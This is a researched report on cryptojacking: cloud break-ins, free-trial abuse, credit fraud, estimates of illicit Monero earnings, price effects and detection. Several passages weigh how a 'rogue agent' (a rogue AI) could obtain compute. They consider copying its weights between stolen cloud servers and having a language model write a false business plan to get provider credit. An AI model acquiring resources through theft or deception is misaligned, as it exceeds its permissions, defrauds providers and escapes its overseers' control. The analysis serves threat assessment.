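
### Servers the victim already rents

TeamTNT, a group that has attacked cloud servers since late 2019, is the best-documented example. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022), a study for the security company Sysdig, found little sign that TeamTNT was more than one person, probably a German man, who goes by Hildegard and joked about his break-ins on Twitter. TeamTNT began by attacking Redis, a database program that many owners had left open to the internet. It then moved on to Docker and Kubernetes, which run software in containers,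 packages that hold a program and everything it needs. An exposed Docker server will run any container a stranger sends it, so the attacker sends one containing a miner.

Some victims install the miner themselves by running a container from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made containers. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) counts 608 containers there with miners, more than in any other category of malicious container. Many malicious containers are disguised as popular software.

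A thief who mines on exposed servers gets only the capacity that their owners have already rented, and can grow only by finding more exposed servers. TeamTNT allegedly broke into more than 10,000 systems in a campaign called Chimaera. The owner's bill may barely change, because cloud providers generally charge for the hours a server is switched on, however busy it is. But if the owner's system adds servers automatically under heavy load, the mining can trigger the rental of more.

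An attacker who captures one server can sometimes gain access to the rest of the account. On Amazon's cloud, a server can request temporary keys with the permissions its owner has given it. In 2022 TeamTNT's scripts began contacting the service that issues these keys. If the permissions are broad enough, a thief can use the keys to start new servers. Lang believes TeamTNT wanted to do this but gives no example of the group succeeding.

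### New servers on a stolen account

A thief with a stolen cloud login doesn't need to look for exposed servers. Google has been working since 2023 to disrupt a group it calls TRIPLESTRENGTH, which mined this way. According to Google Cloud's *H1 2025 Threat Horizons Report* (2025), the group got at least some of its passwords and login cookies from Raccoon, a program that steals them from infected PCs. At first the group started mining servers on the hijacked accounts. Later it used accounts with high privileges to add its own accounts as billing contacts, then used their billing powers to start servers on a larger scale. Google responded by phasing in a mandatory second proof of identity at login and keeping better records of sensitive billing changes.

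The account's quota limits how many servers the thief can run. If it allowed 500 of the hypothetical $48-a-day servers, the thief would add $24,000 to the bill and mine about $515 worth of cryptocurrency each day until someone noticed.

On 9 January 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv who had allegedly mined cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts, according to a Europol announcement reprinted by the Council of Europe (2024). He is suspected of making more than $2 million, according to a fuller reprint by IEU Monitoring (2024). He had been active since 2021, according to the police account in Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminal behind multi-million-dollar cryptojacking operation arrested in Ukraine*. He first used a password-cracking tool to get into 1,500 accounts at a subsidiary of one of the world's largest e-commerce companies. The cloud provider approached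 Europol in January 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine*, so the scheme may have run for more than a year before then.

*Cryptojacking Mastermind Accused of Illegally Mining Over $2 Million Arrested in Ukraine* (Constantinescu, 2024) reports that the accused man allegedly created a million virtual servers, each a slice of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer. The $2 million comes to about $2 per server, which the hypothetical cloud server would mine in two days. The servers are very unlikely to have all run at once, because a million servers only as fast as the hypothetical desktop PC would match the whole example Monero network's 5 billion hashes per second. Presumably he kept starting new servers as the old ones disappeared.

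A rogue agent could cope with this turnover more easily than with the turnover of infected routers, because connections between cloud servers are fast. At 10 gigabits per second, copying 200 gigabytes of model weights takes less than three minutes.

### Free trials and false names

Many providers give new customers some computing for free. GitHub, for instance, allows each free account 2,000 minutes (about 33 hours) a month to build and test code on a machine with two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A mining operation called PurpleUrchin opened accounts automatically, mined with the free allowance and moved on to new accounts.

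Morin (2022), also writing for Sysdig, first described the operation in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* and found about 3,000 accounts, most of them at the hosting company Heroku. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later analyzed more than 250 gigabytes of the operation's own data and counted over 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 at Heroku (*PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*). Unit 42 calls the group Automated Libra and places it in South Africa. In November 2022 the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts every minute.

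Morin estimated that each free GitHub account cost GitHub $15 a month. To earn $137, roughly the price of one XMR at the time, a miner would need several thousand such accounts and would use about $103,000 of GitHub's computing:

$103,000 ÷ $137 ≈ 752

At that rate, 130,000 accounts that each used one full monthly allowance would have brought in only about $2,600. PurpleUrchin's real income is unknown. It mined obscure coins such as Tidecoin and Yenten, and Morin suggests it may have been testing its methods before moving on to more valuable coins.

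On some services, the group used more than the free trial covered and left the bill unpaid, probably after registering with fake or stolen cards. One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was only $190, though the researchers suspect others were much larger.

Providers try to limit this abuse by asking new customers for a working email address, a solved puzzle or a valid payment card, but PurpleUrchin got past such checks at several companies. The Cloud Security Alliance published a report on a similar campaign, in which attackers used free Coursera courses to gain access to Vertex AI, Google's service for building AI models. They started dozens of machines from each fake account.

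A rogue agent would get little from a GitHub trial, because 8 gigabytes of memory holds only a small model and the allowance would run out in a day and a half. It might do better by applying for credit. Charles O. Parks III took about $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers between January and August 2021 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*).

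Parks registered many accounts under various names and companies, including MultiMillionaire LLC. He told one provider he was building an online training company for 10,000 simultaneous students. The providers raised his service levels and, according to the same office's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), let him defer payment. When they asked about his unusual data use and mounting debts, he deflected their questions. He later boasted on YouTube that he had spent ten days writing a script and hadn't worked for the rest of the year. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

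None of this required breaking into anything. A provider will raise a quota for a customer with a believable business, and a language model can easily write a business plan and answer follow-up emails.

### How Sysdig arrived at 53 to 1

Lang estimated that TeamTNT cost its victims $53 for every dollar it mined. The calculation had three steps:

1. Sysdig's researchers collected ten wallet addresses from TeamTNT's known software and traced about 40 XMR in payments to them. At prices from around April 2022, the coins were worth $8,100.
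2. They tested many types of Amazon server and calculated what it would cost to mine one XMR on each. The median was $11,000.
3. They multiplied that cost by the number of coins, which gave a bill of about $430,000.

The ratio is then

$430,000 ÷ $8,100 ≈ 53

The rounded figures don't match exactly, because 40 XMR at $11,000 each would cost $440,000. The published bill corresponds to about 39 XMR, worth about $207 each. Dividing $11,000 by $207 also gives 53, so the number of coins doesn't affect the ratio.

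The researchers probably missed some wallets, because TeamTNT had begun to route its miners through its own server, which kept the wallet address off the infected machines. Counting the missing coins would raise the earnings and the estimated bill by the same proportion, so the ratio of bill to earnings would not change. The ratio does depend on the coin's price. At $300 per XMR, the same servers mining at the same rate would give 37 to 1.

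Lang cites no invoices, so the $430,000 is the list price of the server hours needed to mine the coins. What the victims paid because of TeamTNT was probably less. Many of them were already renting the servers it broke into, and would have paid for those hours anyway. Large customers also often get discounts, and providers sometimes forgive part of a bill. (Google Cloud, for example, has a programme that covers some of the cost of undetected mining for certain customers.)

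The hypothetical cloud server from the first section would need about 292 days to mine one XMR, at a cost of roughly $14,000, or about 47 times the coin's value at $300. This poor return is expected, because people with cheap electricity and their own hardware keep joining the network until little profit is left. The list price of a cloud server also covers buildings, networks, staff and the provider's profit, none of which produces more hashes. Renting a bigger server doesn't help, because Amazon's prices rise roughly in line with the number of processor cores.

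### Why Parks got a better return

Parks mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency with $3.5 million of computing, or about $1 for every $3.50. At TeamTNT's rate, he would have mined about $66,000.

The choice of coin probably explains most of the difference. Parks mined Ether and Litecoin as well as Monero. Ether was well suited to mining on graphics cards, which cloud providers rent out. Lang notes that mining on graphics cards would be more lucrative than mining Monero on processors, but that most cloud servers don't have graphics cards. Parks could order the hardware he wanted, while a thief who breaks into existing servers has to use what is already there. Parks also mined during the 2021 boom in coin prices. The press releases don't break down his earnings by coin, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

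The two costs also measure different things. The figure for Parks is what prosecutors say the services he obtained from the two providers were worth, while Lang's comes from test servers.

A thief could not get the same return from Ether today, because its network, Ethereum, ended mining in September 2022. The two ratios also differ too much to apply safely to other cases. If the Ukrainian suspect mined $2 million, Parks's ratio would put the computing he used at $7 million, while TeamTNT's ratio would put it at $106 million.

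### How often thieves mine, and how soon they start

Google Cloud publishes figures on break-ins in its *Threat Horizons* reports. SC Magazine summarised the first, from 2021. The table adds figures from Google Cloud's *September 2022 Threat Horizons Report* (2022) and from a later edition quoted in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (2024).

| Period | What Google counted | Share involving mining |
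|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 recently compromised cloud servers | 86% |
| April to June 2022 | Incidents | 65% |
| July to December 2023 | Intrusions | 65% |
| January to June 2024 | Intrusions | Nearly 59% |

Mining was the most common purpose throughout, though its share seems to have fallen. The first figure, 86%, comes from only 50 servers, so the drop may partly be chance. All four figures also leave out break-ins that nobody noticed. A miner that runs a processor at full speed is easier to notice than someone copying files, so the figures probably overstate mining's share.

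Mining appears much rarer in a different sample, the cases from the second half of 2025 that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled across several cloud providers. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that attackers went after data in 73% of these cases. Only 5% involved hijacked resources, and the examples given are of phishing, not mining. But companies usually call in Mandiant for serious break-ins, and few would do so over a miner, so these cases are weak evidence of how common mining is.

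In 58% of the 2021 cases, the attacker downloaded mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in. Google's announcement, *Illicit coin mining, ransomware, APTs target cloud users* (Mechler and Rosenblatt, 2021), also gives the 22-second figure. No person works that fast, so the attackers must have automated the whole sequence. According to Google's 2022 report, miners often expect to lose a server soon and rely on breaking into many.

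The H1 2026 report measures speed from an earlier point, the day a software flaw becomes public. In December 2025, attackers were installing Monero miners about 48 hours after the disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites. Owners who took a week to install the patch were therefore exposed for several days.

Attackers may also be changing how they get in. Software flaws accounted for 44.5% of break-ins on Google Cloud in the second half of 2025. Google compares this with 2.9% in the first half, but its *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H2 2025* (2025) lists two software categories at 2.9% each, so the fairer comparison is with about 6%. The 6% figure is also uncertain, because the first-half percentages all match whole numbers out of 34, which suggests Google may have counted as few as 34 incidents.

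If the change is real, it affects how much computing power a thief can take. A software flaw typically gives an attacker one server with a fixed capacity, while a login to the cloud account lets them start hundreds. Attackers can still get from a server to the account, and AI now helps them do it. In one case from the H1 2026 report, attackers used language models to automate the search for credentials and went from a developer's computer to full control of a company's cloud account in less than 72 hours.

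### Break-ins through AI gateways

Companies that use several AI models often send their requests through a gateway, a server that holds the API keys for each model provider and passes the requests on. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems, including break-ins through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. The attackers stole credentials, set up ways to keep their access, and mined cryptocurrency.

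A gateway is poorly suited to mining because the models usually run elsewhere, so it needs no graphics cards and mines no faster than any other small server. Its API keys are probably worth far more than anything it could mine. But an attacker can take the keys and mine as well, and adding a miner to an automated break-in takes almost no extra effort.

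## How much Monero and money illicit mining produced

The operations described so far earned from a few thousand dollars to a few million. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil made the most thorough attempt to estimate what illicit mining earned as a whole. They added up what mining pools had paid to wallets found in malware between July 2014 and April 2019, and arrived at about 741,000 XMR, or 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation. The coins were worth about $58 million at the exchange rates on the days the pools paid.

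### Counting the coins through the pools

Many mining pools let anyone type in a wallet address and see how much the pool has paid it, which Monero's own ledger conceals. The researchers therefore needed the thieves' addresses, and they could get these from the malware. They worked in six steps:

1. They gathered about 4.5 million suspicious files dating from 2007 to early 2019, most of them from antivirus and security companies' collections.
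2. They kept a file if at least ten antivirus programs flagged it and it showed signs of mining, such as contacting a known pool. This left 1,017,110 miners and 212,923 helper files, such as programs that download a miner, or about 1.2 million in all.
3. They searched the files for wallet addresses and ran them on isolated test machines to see which addresses they sent to the pools. From 103,894 files they extracted 16,050 different wallets, email addresses and other account names.
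4. They grouped files into campaigns. Two files belonged together if, for example, they paid the same wallet, came from the same download address or connected through the same intermediate server.
5. They looked up every wallet at all the main pools that publish payments, repeating this over ten months up to April 2019, and added up the totals.
6. They converted each payment into dollars at that day's exchange rate. Where a pool gave only a total without dates, they used an average of $54 per coin.

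The pools showed payments totaling 740,927 XMR to 2,235 campaigns. This total is much more reliable than the estimates for browser mining, which depend on guesses about visitors and their computers.

### What the coins were worth

The dollar figure is less certain than the number of coins, because nobody knows when the thieves sold them. The average value at payment was

$58,000,000 ÷ 740,927 = $78

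per coin. At $180 a coin, the rate used in June 2018 in Palo Alto Networks' *The Rise of the Cryptocurrency Miners*, the same coins would have been worth $133 million.

The difference is far greater for the early campaigns. One wallet, active from September 2014, received 32,886 XMR, mostly when a coin cost a dollar or two. The coins were worth about $53,000 when they arrived. An owner who kept them all until the price reached $180 would have had $5.9 million, more than a hundred times as much.

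The best evidence on when such thieves sell comes from Bitcoin's public ledger. "Botcoin", Huang's first paper on the subject, traced the coins that botnets mined between December 2011 and November 2013. According to UC San Diego's *Using stolen computer processing cycles to mine Bitcoin*, most operators sent their coins to an exchange within a few days. Kirill Levchenko, one of the paper's lead authors, took this as a sign that they were not Bitcoin enthusiasts who had turned to crime. If Monero thieves also sell quickly, $58 million is close to what they received. But nobody can check this on Monero's ledger, and a few large operators who held their coins through 2017 could have made much more.

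### A few campaigns took most of it

The ten largest campaigns mined 441,305 XMR, about 60% of the total, and the largest one alone mined 163,756, or 22%. Most of the others earned little:

| Monero mined | Campaigns | Share of campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 XMR | 2,013 | 90% |
| 100 to 1,000 XMR | 154 | 7% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 XMR | 53 | 2% |
| Over 10,000 XMR | 15 | 0.7% |

(Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil write that 99% of campaigns earned under 100 XMR, but their own breakdown, used here, gives 90%.)

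Payments to individual wallets are almost as concentrated as payments to campaigns. The ten highest-earning wallets received about 402,000 XMR, or 55% of the coins paid to all the wallets. The way the researchers grouped the files could explain part of the concentration among campaigns. Some criminals rent access to other people's botnets, and if several rented from the same unknown supplier, the method might have merged them into one campaign. The largest campaign, which the researchers named Freebuf, has seven wallets, linked partly through web addresses that forwarded its miners to a pool.

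Earnings were even more concentrated at the very top in dollars than in Monero. Freebuf's coins were worth about $20 million when the pools paid them, a third of the total. A campaign's dollar earnings depended at least as much on when it mined as on how many machines it had. Five of the other nine largest campaigns started in 2014 or early 2015, when Monero was very cheap. They mined a fifth of all the coins, but those coins were worth only about $550,000 at payment, or 1% of the dollar total.

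These figures suggest that illicit mining would be an unreliable way for a rogue agent to pay for rented servers. Nine in ten campaigns earned less than 100 XMR, which is worth $7,800 at the average price. That would rent one of the $48-a-day servers from the earlier example for a little over five months. Some of the most profitable campaigns were simple, using ordinary mining software and free hosting on sites such as GitHub and Dropbox.

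### What the count leaves out

The largest known gap comes from minergate, a pool that doesn't publish what it pays. The researchers found 4,980 email addresses used as minergate accounts, about twice the number of wallets whose payments they could see. These accounts probably earned less Monero on average than the wallets did, because a few wallets with very high earnings pull up the average and minergate also handled other coins. The missing amount could still be large, since the true total would be nearly three times as high if the averages were equal.

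Several other kinds of mining are missing too:

- Browser mining, such as Coinhive's 1.18% of blocks.
- Most mining on hijacked cloud accounts. A thief who starts his own servers can install an ordinary mining program on them, so antivirus companies may never receive a suspicious file.
- Malware that never reached the collections, or that fewer than ten antivirus programs recognised.
- Botnets that keep the wallet address on the operator's own server, as TeamTNT later did.
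- Coins other than Monero. The researchers also found wallets for Zcash, Ethereum and several smaller currencies, but didn't add up their earnings. They did check Bitcoin, where the pools they could query had paid the thieves less than $5,000.

The estimate could also be too high, but errors in that direction are probably smaller. Developers of mining software often set it to mine for themselves a few per cent of the time, as a donation. A donation wallet can therefore appear in many criminals' malware while also collecting from honest miners. The researchers found and excluded 14 donation wallets, and saw no sign of others.

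Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil also counted everything paid to a wallet found in malware as stolen, though its owner might have mined with his own machines as well. This matters most for two of the ten largest campaigns, which each had one wallet and only a few known files (six and nine). They suggest that such campaigns either infected many victims with few files or were good at avoiding detection, but a lawful miner whose wallet ended up in a few pieces of malware would look much the same. If both campaigns were entirely lawful, which seems unlikely, the total would fall by $7 million, to about $51 million.

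On balance, then, 741,000 XMR is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Other estimates

Palo Alto Networks had made a similar count ten months earlier. Its researcher extracted 2,341 Monero wallets from 629,126 pieces of malware and looked them up at the mining pools. The pools had paid these wallets 798,613 XMR, 5% of the roughly 16 million XMR that existed at the time.

The two results agree well, but they are not independent. Palo Alto Networks supplied about half the files that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil analysed, and nine of the ten highest-earning wallets are the same in both studies. The recorded total paid to the top wallet was 88,449 XMR in 2018 but 82,985 XMR in 2019, although the total ever paid to a wallet cannot fall. Presumably some pools had closed or deleted old records by 2019, or the two teams had consulted different pools. This discrepancy is another reason to think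 that the later study's total is too low.

Published dollar values for these coins vary much more than the number of coins:

| Source | XMR | Value | Value per coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil | 740,927 | $58 million | $78 |
| iTnews' *Malware groups mine five percent of all Monero*, reporting Palo Alto Networks' count | 798,613 | At least $97 million | $121 |
| Palo Alto Networks, main calculation | 798,613 | $144 million | $180 |
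| Palo Alto Networks, conclusion | 798,613 | $175 million | $219 |

The highest value is three times the lowest, though the number of coins differs by only 8%. Only Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used the price on the day of each payment, so theirs is the best estimate of what the thieves could have earned by selling the coins immediately.

Palo Alto Networks also checked how fast the wallets were mining at one moment in June 2018. Their combined rate was 19.5 million hashes per second, which would have earned about $30,400 a day, or $11 million a year. The company estimated this at roughly 2% of the Monero network's total rate. It was probably nearer 4%, because Rüth and colleagues had measured the whole network at 462 million hashes per second that spring. The higher figure also fits the wallets' share of all coins.

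Bitcoin botnets had earned far less. UC San Diego reports that the ten operations studied in "Botcoin" mined at least 4,500 bitcoins in two years. These were worth about $118,000 when the botnets received them and $2.8 million in February 2014, when the university announced the study. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil list 14,979 bitcoins for the same study. Nearly all of the difference comes from one pool operator's rough estimate that a single botnet had mined 10,000 bitcoins when each cost about a dollar.

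Some of the growth from $118,000 to $58 million reflects a wider search. Huang's team examined about 2,000 pieces of malware and followed the trade for two years, while the later study covered more than a million files and nearly five years of payments. But illicit mining had also become more lucrative after Monero arrived and its price rose sharply in 2017.

No comparable estimate exists for the years since April 2019. The figures for those years cover single groups or defendants, such as the $2 million that the Ukrainian suspect allegedly made. The best-known annual survey of cryptocurrency crime, Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), leaves Monero out of its analysis.

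A rough calculation suggests that the trade would be smaller today if thieves had kept the same 4.37% share. Monero now creates about 432 new coins a day, so the thieves would get about 19. At the $300 price used in the earlier examples, they would be worth about $2.1 million a year. The thieves' real share could be higher or lower, but much of the Monero they mined before 2019 came from block rewards several times larger than today's.

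The measured earnings of mining malware, from the first botnets in "Botcoin" to April 2019, total tens of millions of dollars, nearly all in Monero. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's figure of $58 million averages about $12 million a year over the period they covered. That would rent about four clusters for a year, each like the thousand-machine cluster that the ShadowRay attackers captured from a single victim.

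## How coin prices and mining algorithms moved the volume of attacks

Security companies often attribute rises and falls in cryptojacking to coin prices, a reasonable explanation since thieves earn coins and most presumably want dollars. The companies' own attack counts support this explanation for 2018, but much less well for later years.

### Symantec's counts for 2017 and 2018

The antivirus company Symantec blocked about 16 million cryptojacking attacks in 2017 and 69 million in 2018, as Varlioglu and colleagues report. The yearly total roughly quadrupled even though, according to Symantec's *ISTR 24* (2019), Monero's price fell 87% during 2018, from $362 in January to $48 in December.

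The monthly counts, however, show that attacks fell with coin prices in 2018. Symantec (2019) blocked about 8 million attacks a month from December 2017 to February 2018, when coins were at or near record prices, but only 3.5 million in December 2018. The total for 2017 is low because the surge began so late that December alone made up about half of it. The drop in 2018 was still only about half. An installed miner costs the thief nothing to run, so he has no reason to remove it when coins get cheaper.

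The surge had two likely causes, both named by Symantec: the rise in coin prices and the launch of Coinhive, which made browser mining easy. They happened within a few months of each other, so it's impossible to tell from the counts which mattered more.

IBM saw the opposite trend in 2018, a 450% increase in cryptojacking. The most common type of attack Symantec saw that year was mining through infected websites, so its count may mainly reflect the decline of browser mining. IBM may have been seeing more attacks on company networks.

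### Later counts

The firewall maker SonicWall also saw attacks fade in late 2018. Its *Cryptojacking in 2019* (2019) then counted 52.7 million attacks in the first half of 2019, as bitcoin's price recovered. During the price boom of 2021, thieves turned to free computing services. That April, Drew DeVault of the code-hosting company SourceHut described a "massive outbreak" of mining abuse (quoted in Willison 2021).

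In 2023 the volume of attacks stopped following coin prices. SonicWall (2023) reported 399% more attacks in the first half of the year, or about five times as many as before. Monero cost about $207 in spring 2022, $137 that autumn and $196 in January 2025, and its price never came close to rising fivefold in between. Cointelegraph's *‘Cryptojacking’ rises 30% to record highs despite crypto slump* describes another record number of attacks while prices were falling.

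In 2025 a rising coin price again looked like a possible cause of attacks. In *Digging Gold with a Spoon*, Cartagena, Grana and Go (2025) describe mining malware that returned that April, and note that Monero rose from $196 to $285 between January and May. They also mention, as another possible cause, an April update that improved XMRig, the mining program the malware used. The operators emptied their first script on 22 April, before the rally ended, so this campaign is weak evidence that the price drove attacks.

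The figure usually given for cryptojacking's growth in 2025 is 20%. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* (2026) gives it for the whole cryptojacking market without a source. The Economist's *Crypto-miners are quietly colonising computers* (2026) also applies it to all cryptojacking, and credits GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet. The figure appears to come from a single sentence in which GreyNoise (2025) reported that *cloud* cryptojacking rose roughly 20% in 2025. GreyNoise published it in early November, almost two months before the year ended, and did not explain how it measured the increase.

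| Period | Monero's price | Attacks counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Rising steeply | 16 million (Symantec) |
| 2018 | $362 in January, $48 in December | 69 million (Symantec) |
| First half of 2019 | Recovering | 52.7 million (SonicWall) |
| First half of 2023 | $137 the previous autumn | Up 399% (SonicWall) |
| 2025 | $196 in January, $285 in May | Cloud attacks up about 20% (GreyNoise) |

### What the companies count

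These figures don't form a single series. SonicWall's *2026 Cyber Protect Report* (2026) counts a hit each time a detection rule triggers, including repeats from the same source. It also counts ticks, the separate time intervals in which a threat appears. In 2025, hits for the more serious intrusion attempts rose 20.8% while ticks fell 12.2%. One rule produced billions of hits, so a few persistent attackers or a new rule could change a total considerably. That might explain part of the jump in 2023. SonicWall's summary of 2025 gives no figure for cryptojacking.

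Symantec counted the events it blocked on customers' devices. A browser miner could add to that count at every page visit, while a miner that ran unnoticed for a year added nothing. Combining Symantec's and SonicWall's totals could count the same attack twice, because an office might use both Symantec's antivirus program and SonicWall's firewall. Each total also grows when the company gains customers.

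Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's count of new Monero-mining files fell in 2018, the year Symantec's count quadrupled. They found about 31,000 files that first appeared in 2017 and 6,200 from 2018. Another 14,000 had no date, but the count would have fallen even if all of them came from 2018.

Mining's share of all malware can also mislead, because it rises when other malware declines. DigitalMoneyBox's *Crypto Mining Malware and Open Source Malware Packages Doubled in Q1 2025* covers malicious packages that the company Sonatype found in public code libraries. Mining's share doubled from 3.5% to 7%, but the total fell from over 34,000 packages to 17,954, so the number of mining packages rose only about 6%, from about 1,190 to 1,257. CNews' *На криптоджекинг пришлось 63% активности вредоносных семейств* (2026) reports the most recent figure, from the Russian security company Informzashchita, which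 attributes 63% of malware activity to cryptojacking. That figure, too, could reflect more mining or less of everything else.

### Why a higher price helps thieves less than it seems

GreyNoise calculates that if bitcoin rose from $70,000 to $110,000, the same mining power would earn 57% more. That is true only if nobody else starts mining. A miner's income depends on the price divided by the network's hash rate:

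**income per hash = blocks per day × reward × coin price ÷ hashes the whole network does per day**

The hypothetical desktop from the first section earned 13 cents a day at $300 per XMR. If the price doubled and nothing else changed, it would earn 26 cents. If the higher price also drew in enough honest miners to raise the network's hash rate from 5 billion to 8 billion hashes per second, it would earn 16 cents. If the hash rate doubled along with the price, the desktop would earn 13 cents again.

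Honest miners have a reason to join whenever a hash earns more than it costs them. If they could join and leave freely, a hash would end up earning about what it costs the least efficient honest miner still mining, so a thief's income per hash would depend on that miner's costs and hardly at all on the coin's price. In practice, people need time to buy and install machines, so thieves gain most in the first weeks of a sudden price rise. When the price falls, some honest miners switch off their machines, which reduces the loss for the remaining miners, including thieves.

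The thieves' move from Bitcoin to Monero shows that a coin's price alone is a poor guide to which coin they will mine. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found 223 Bitcoin-mining files from 2014 and 115 from 2015, while the number of Monero-mining files rose from 281 to about 1,600. A bitcoin cost hundreds of dollars then and a Monero coin no more than a dollar or two, but a PC could still earn a useful share of Monero's rewards.

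Prices may still affect which machines are worth infecting. Alex Delamotte of the security company SentinelOne told The Economist that laptops and phones have replaced company servers as the main targets, and attributed this to Monero's rising value. This makes sense if slow devices take as much effort to infect as fast ones, because higher income per hash makes more of the slow ones worth infecting. GreyNoise, however, believes attackers prefer servers because they are faster and run all the time.

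### Three algorithm changes

A new mining algorithm can cut off a thief's income whatever the coin's price. Monero changed its algorithm on 6 April 2018, 18 October 2018 and 9 March 2019, and each time the old mining software stopped producing valid hashes. Honest miners could download the new version, but a botnet operator had to update every infected machine, and anyone who had paid a botnet's owner to install mining software had to pay again. Software that nobody updated kept using the victims' electricity without earning anything.

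Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil write that about 72%, 89% and 96% of campaigns ceased at the three changes. If these were successive losses, only two or three of the 2,235 campaigns would have survived. But each percentage is a share of all the campaigns ever recorded, including those that had ended years earlier. Their breakdown by earnings gives the number still active after each change:

| Monero mined | Active after April 2018 | After October 2018 | After March 2019 |
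|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 XMR | 495 | 183 | 54 |
| 100 to 1,000 XMR | 89 | 42 | 20 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 XMR | 26 | 10 | 3 |
| Over 10,000 XMR | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 615 | 240 | 79 |

Of the campaigns active after April 2018, about 39% were active after October, and a third of those were active after March. These rates are somewhat imprecise because some campaigns started between the changes. The loss in April is unknown because the paper does not give the number of campaigns running just before that change.

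Many of these campaigns would have ended anyway, because nearly two thirds of all campaigns lasted less than a year and Monero's price was falling sharply for most of this period. The researchers also stopped collecting data in April 2019, so anyone slow to update after the March change would appear to have quit.

The best evidence that an algorithm change ended campaigns comes from the ten largest. Five of them stopped in April 2018, including three that had run since September 2014, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The algorithm change may not be the only reason. Six of the campaigns that earned over 10,000 XMR used only one pool, dwarfpool, so a problem there could have stopped several at once. Two others in the top ten stopped in February 2019, a few weeks before the March change, but the 96% figure includes them.

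The April change therefore probably ended some large campaigns that their operators had neglected. The effect of the later two changes is harder to separate from normal turnover. Campaigns could survive if their operators kept the software current. One campaign, USA-138, mined from more than 13,000 internet addresses after the April change and was still receiving payments after the October one.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggest changing the mining algorithm more often as a defence against botnets. This would make stolen machines less valuable to miners without anyone having to find the machines. It would not affect a rogue agent running its own model on a stolen server, because the agent would not be mining.

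### RandomX and the end of Ether mining

In November 2019 Monero's developers settled on one algorithm, RandomX, which again favoured ordinary processors. They have kept it since, so a thief can now install a miner and leave it for years without an algorithm change making it useless. The same mining program, XMRig, runs on Windows PCs, Linux servers and rented cloud machines. Security Boulevard's *Use of XMRig Cryptominer by Threat Actors Expanding* (2026) quotes a researcher who says it lets attackers make money from machines of any size.

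Ethereum, the most important coin mined on graphics cards, ended mining in September 2022. Its network now chooses who adds each block from among people who have deposited Ether as security. Owners could switch their cards to smaller coins, but each card that joined reduced the others' share of the rewards. After the change, a stolen card earned a miner much less, though it was as fast as before.

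The total number of attacks didn't obviously fall as a result, probably because most stolen machines have no suitable graphics card. SonicWall's fivefold increase came only months later, in the first half of 2023. Some thieves also kept mining on graphics cards. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes attackers who broke in through Ray, the program that the ShadowRay campaign exploited, and hid their use of the cards.

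### Switching between uses

Thieves generally switch to whatever pays best on the machines they can get, whether that is a different coin or a different crime. Symantec's *ISTR* (2018) reports that the average ransom demand fell to $522 in 2017, less than half the previous year's, and suggests that many criminals turned to mining while coins were valuable. IBM likewise linked the 450% rise in mining that it reported to falling returns from ransomware, which had declined by 45%. Symantec's *ISTR 24* (2019) reports that some criminals moved on to more lucrative crimes when coin prices fell, and highlights the theft of payment details from online shops.

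The companies are interpreting their own totals, which don't track individual criminals from one crime to another. The shift from Bitcoin to Monero in malware files is more direct evidence.

Some operators combine mining with other ways of making money from the machines they infect. Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* describes an operator who has infected PCs since at least late 2023, both to mine on them and to earn commissions by sending their owners to fake software registration pages. The Hacker News' *New Chaos Variant Targets Misconfigured Cloud Deployments, Adds SOCKS Proxy* (2026) reports that a new version of the Chaos botnet's software added a proxy, which routes other people's traffic through the victim's machine.

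Thieves also sometimes miss a more profitable use of what they steal. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, reports that attackers mined cryptocurrency on gateways to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. They could probably have earned more by selling access to the models, as other thieves have done since 2024.

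## How hidden mining is detected, and how much is missed

Every count of cryptojacking includes only the mining that someone noticed. People notice miners by the processor load, the traffic to a mining pool, the miner's code, the purchase of new machines or the bill. Thieves can hide some of these signs, but they usually earn less when they do.

### The signals, and who can see them

Mining pays best when it keeps the processor busy all the time, whereas most other programs work in bursts. Musch and colleagues used this difference to search for mining websites. They counted a site as mining if one function used at least 10% of the processor. On average, the busiest function on a site used 0.2%.

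A PC's owner may notice the load from hidden mining within minutes. When Varlioglu and colleagues opened a film site that mined cryptocurrency, the computer's temperature rose from 47 to 85 °C. People who rent a server can't feel it heat up, so someone has to watch its usage figures to detect mining.

Many miners run below full speed to avoid attention. Hong, Yang and colleagues examined 100 mining sites by hand for *How You Get Shot in the Back* and found that 56 limited their use of the processor. A miner running at a quarter of full speed earns only a quarter as much. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil point out that malware that controls a computer can also falsify the computer's usage figures. A cloud provider can avoid this problem by measuring the load from outside the rented server.

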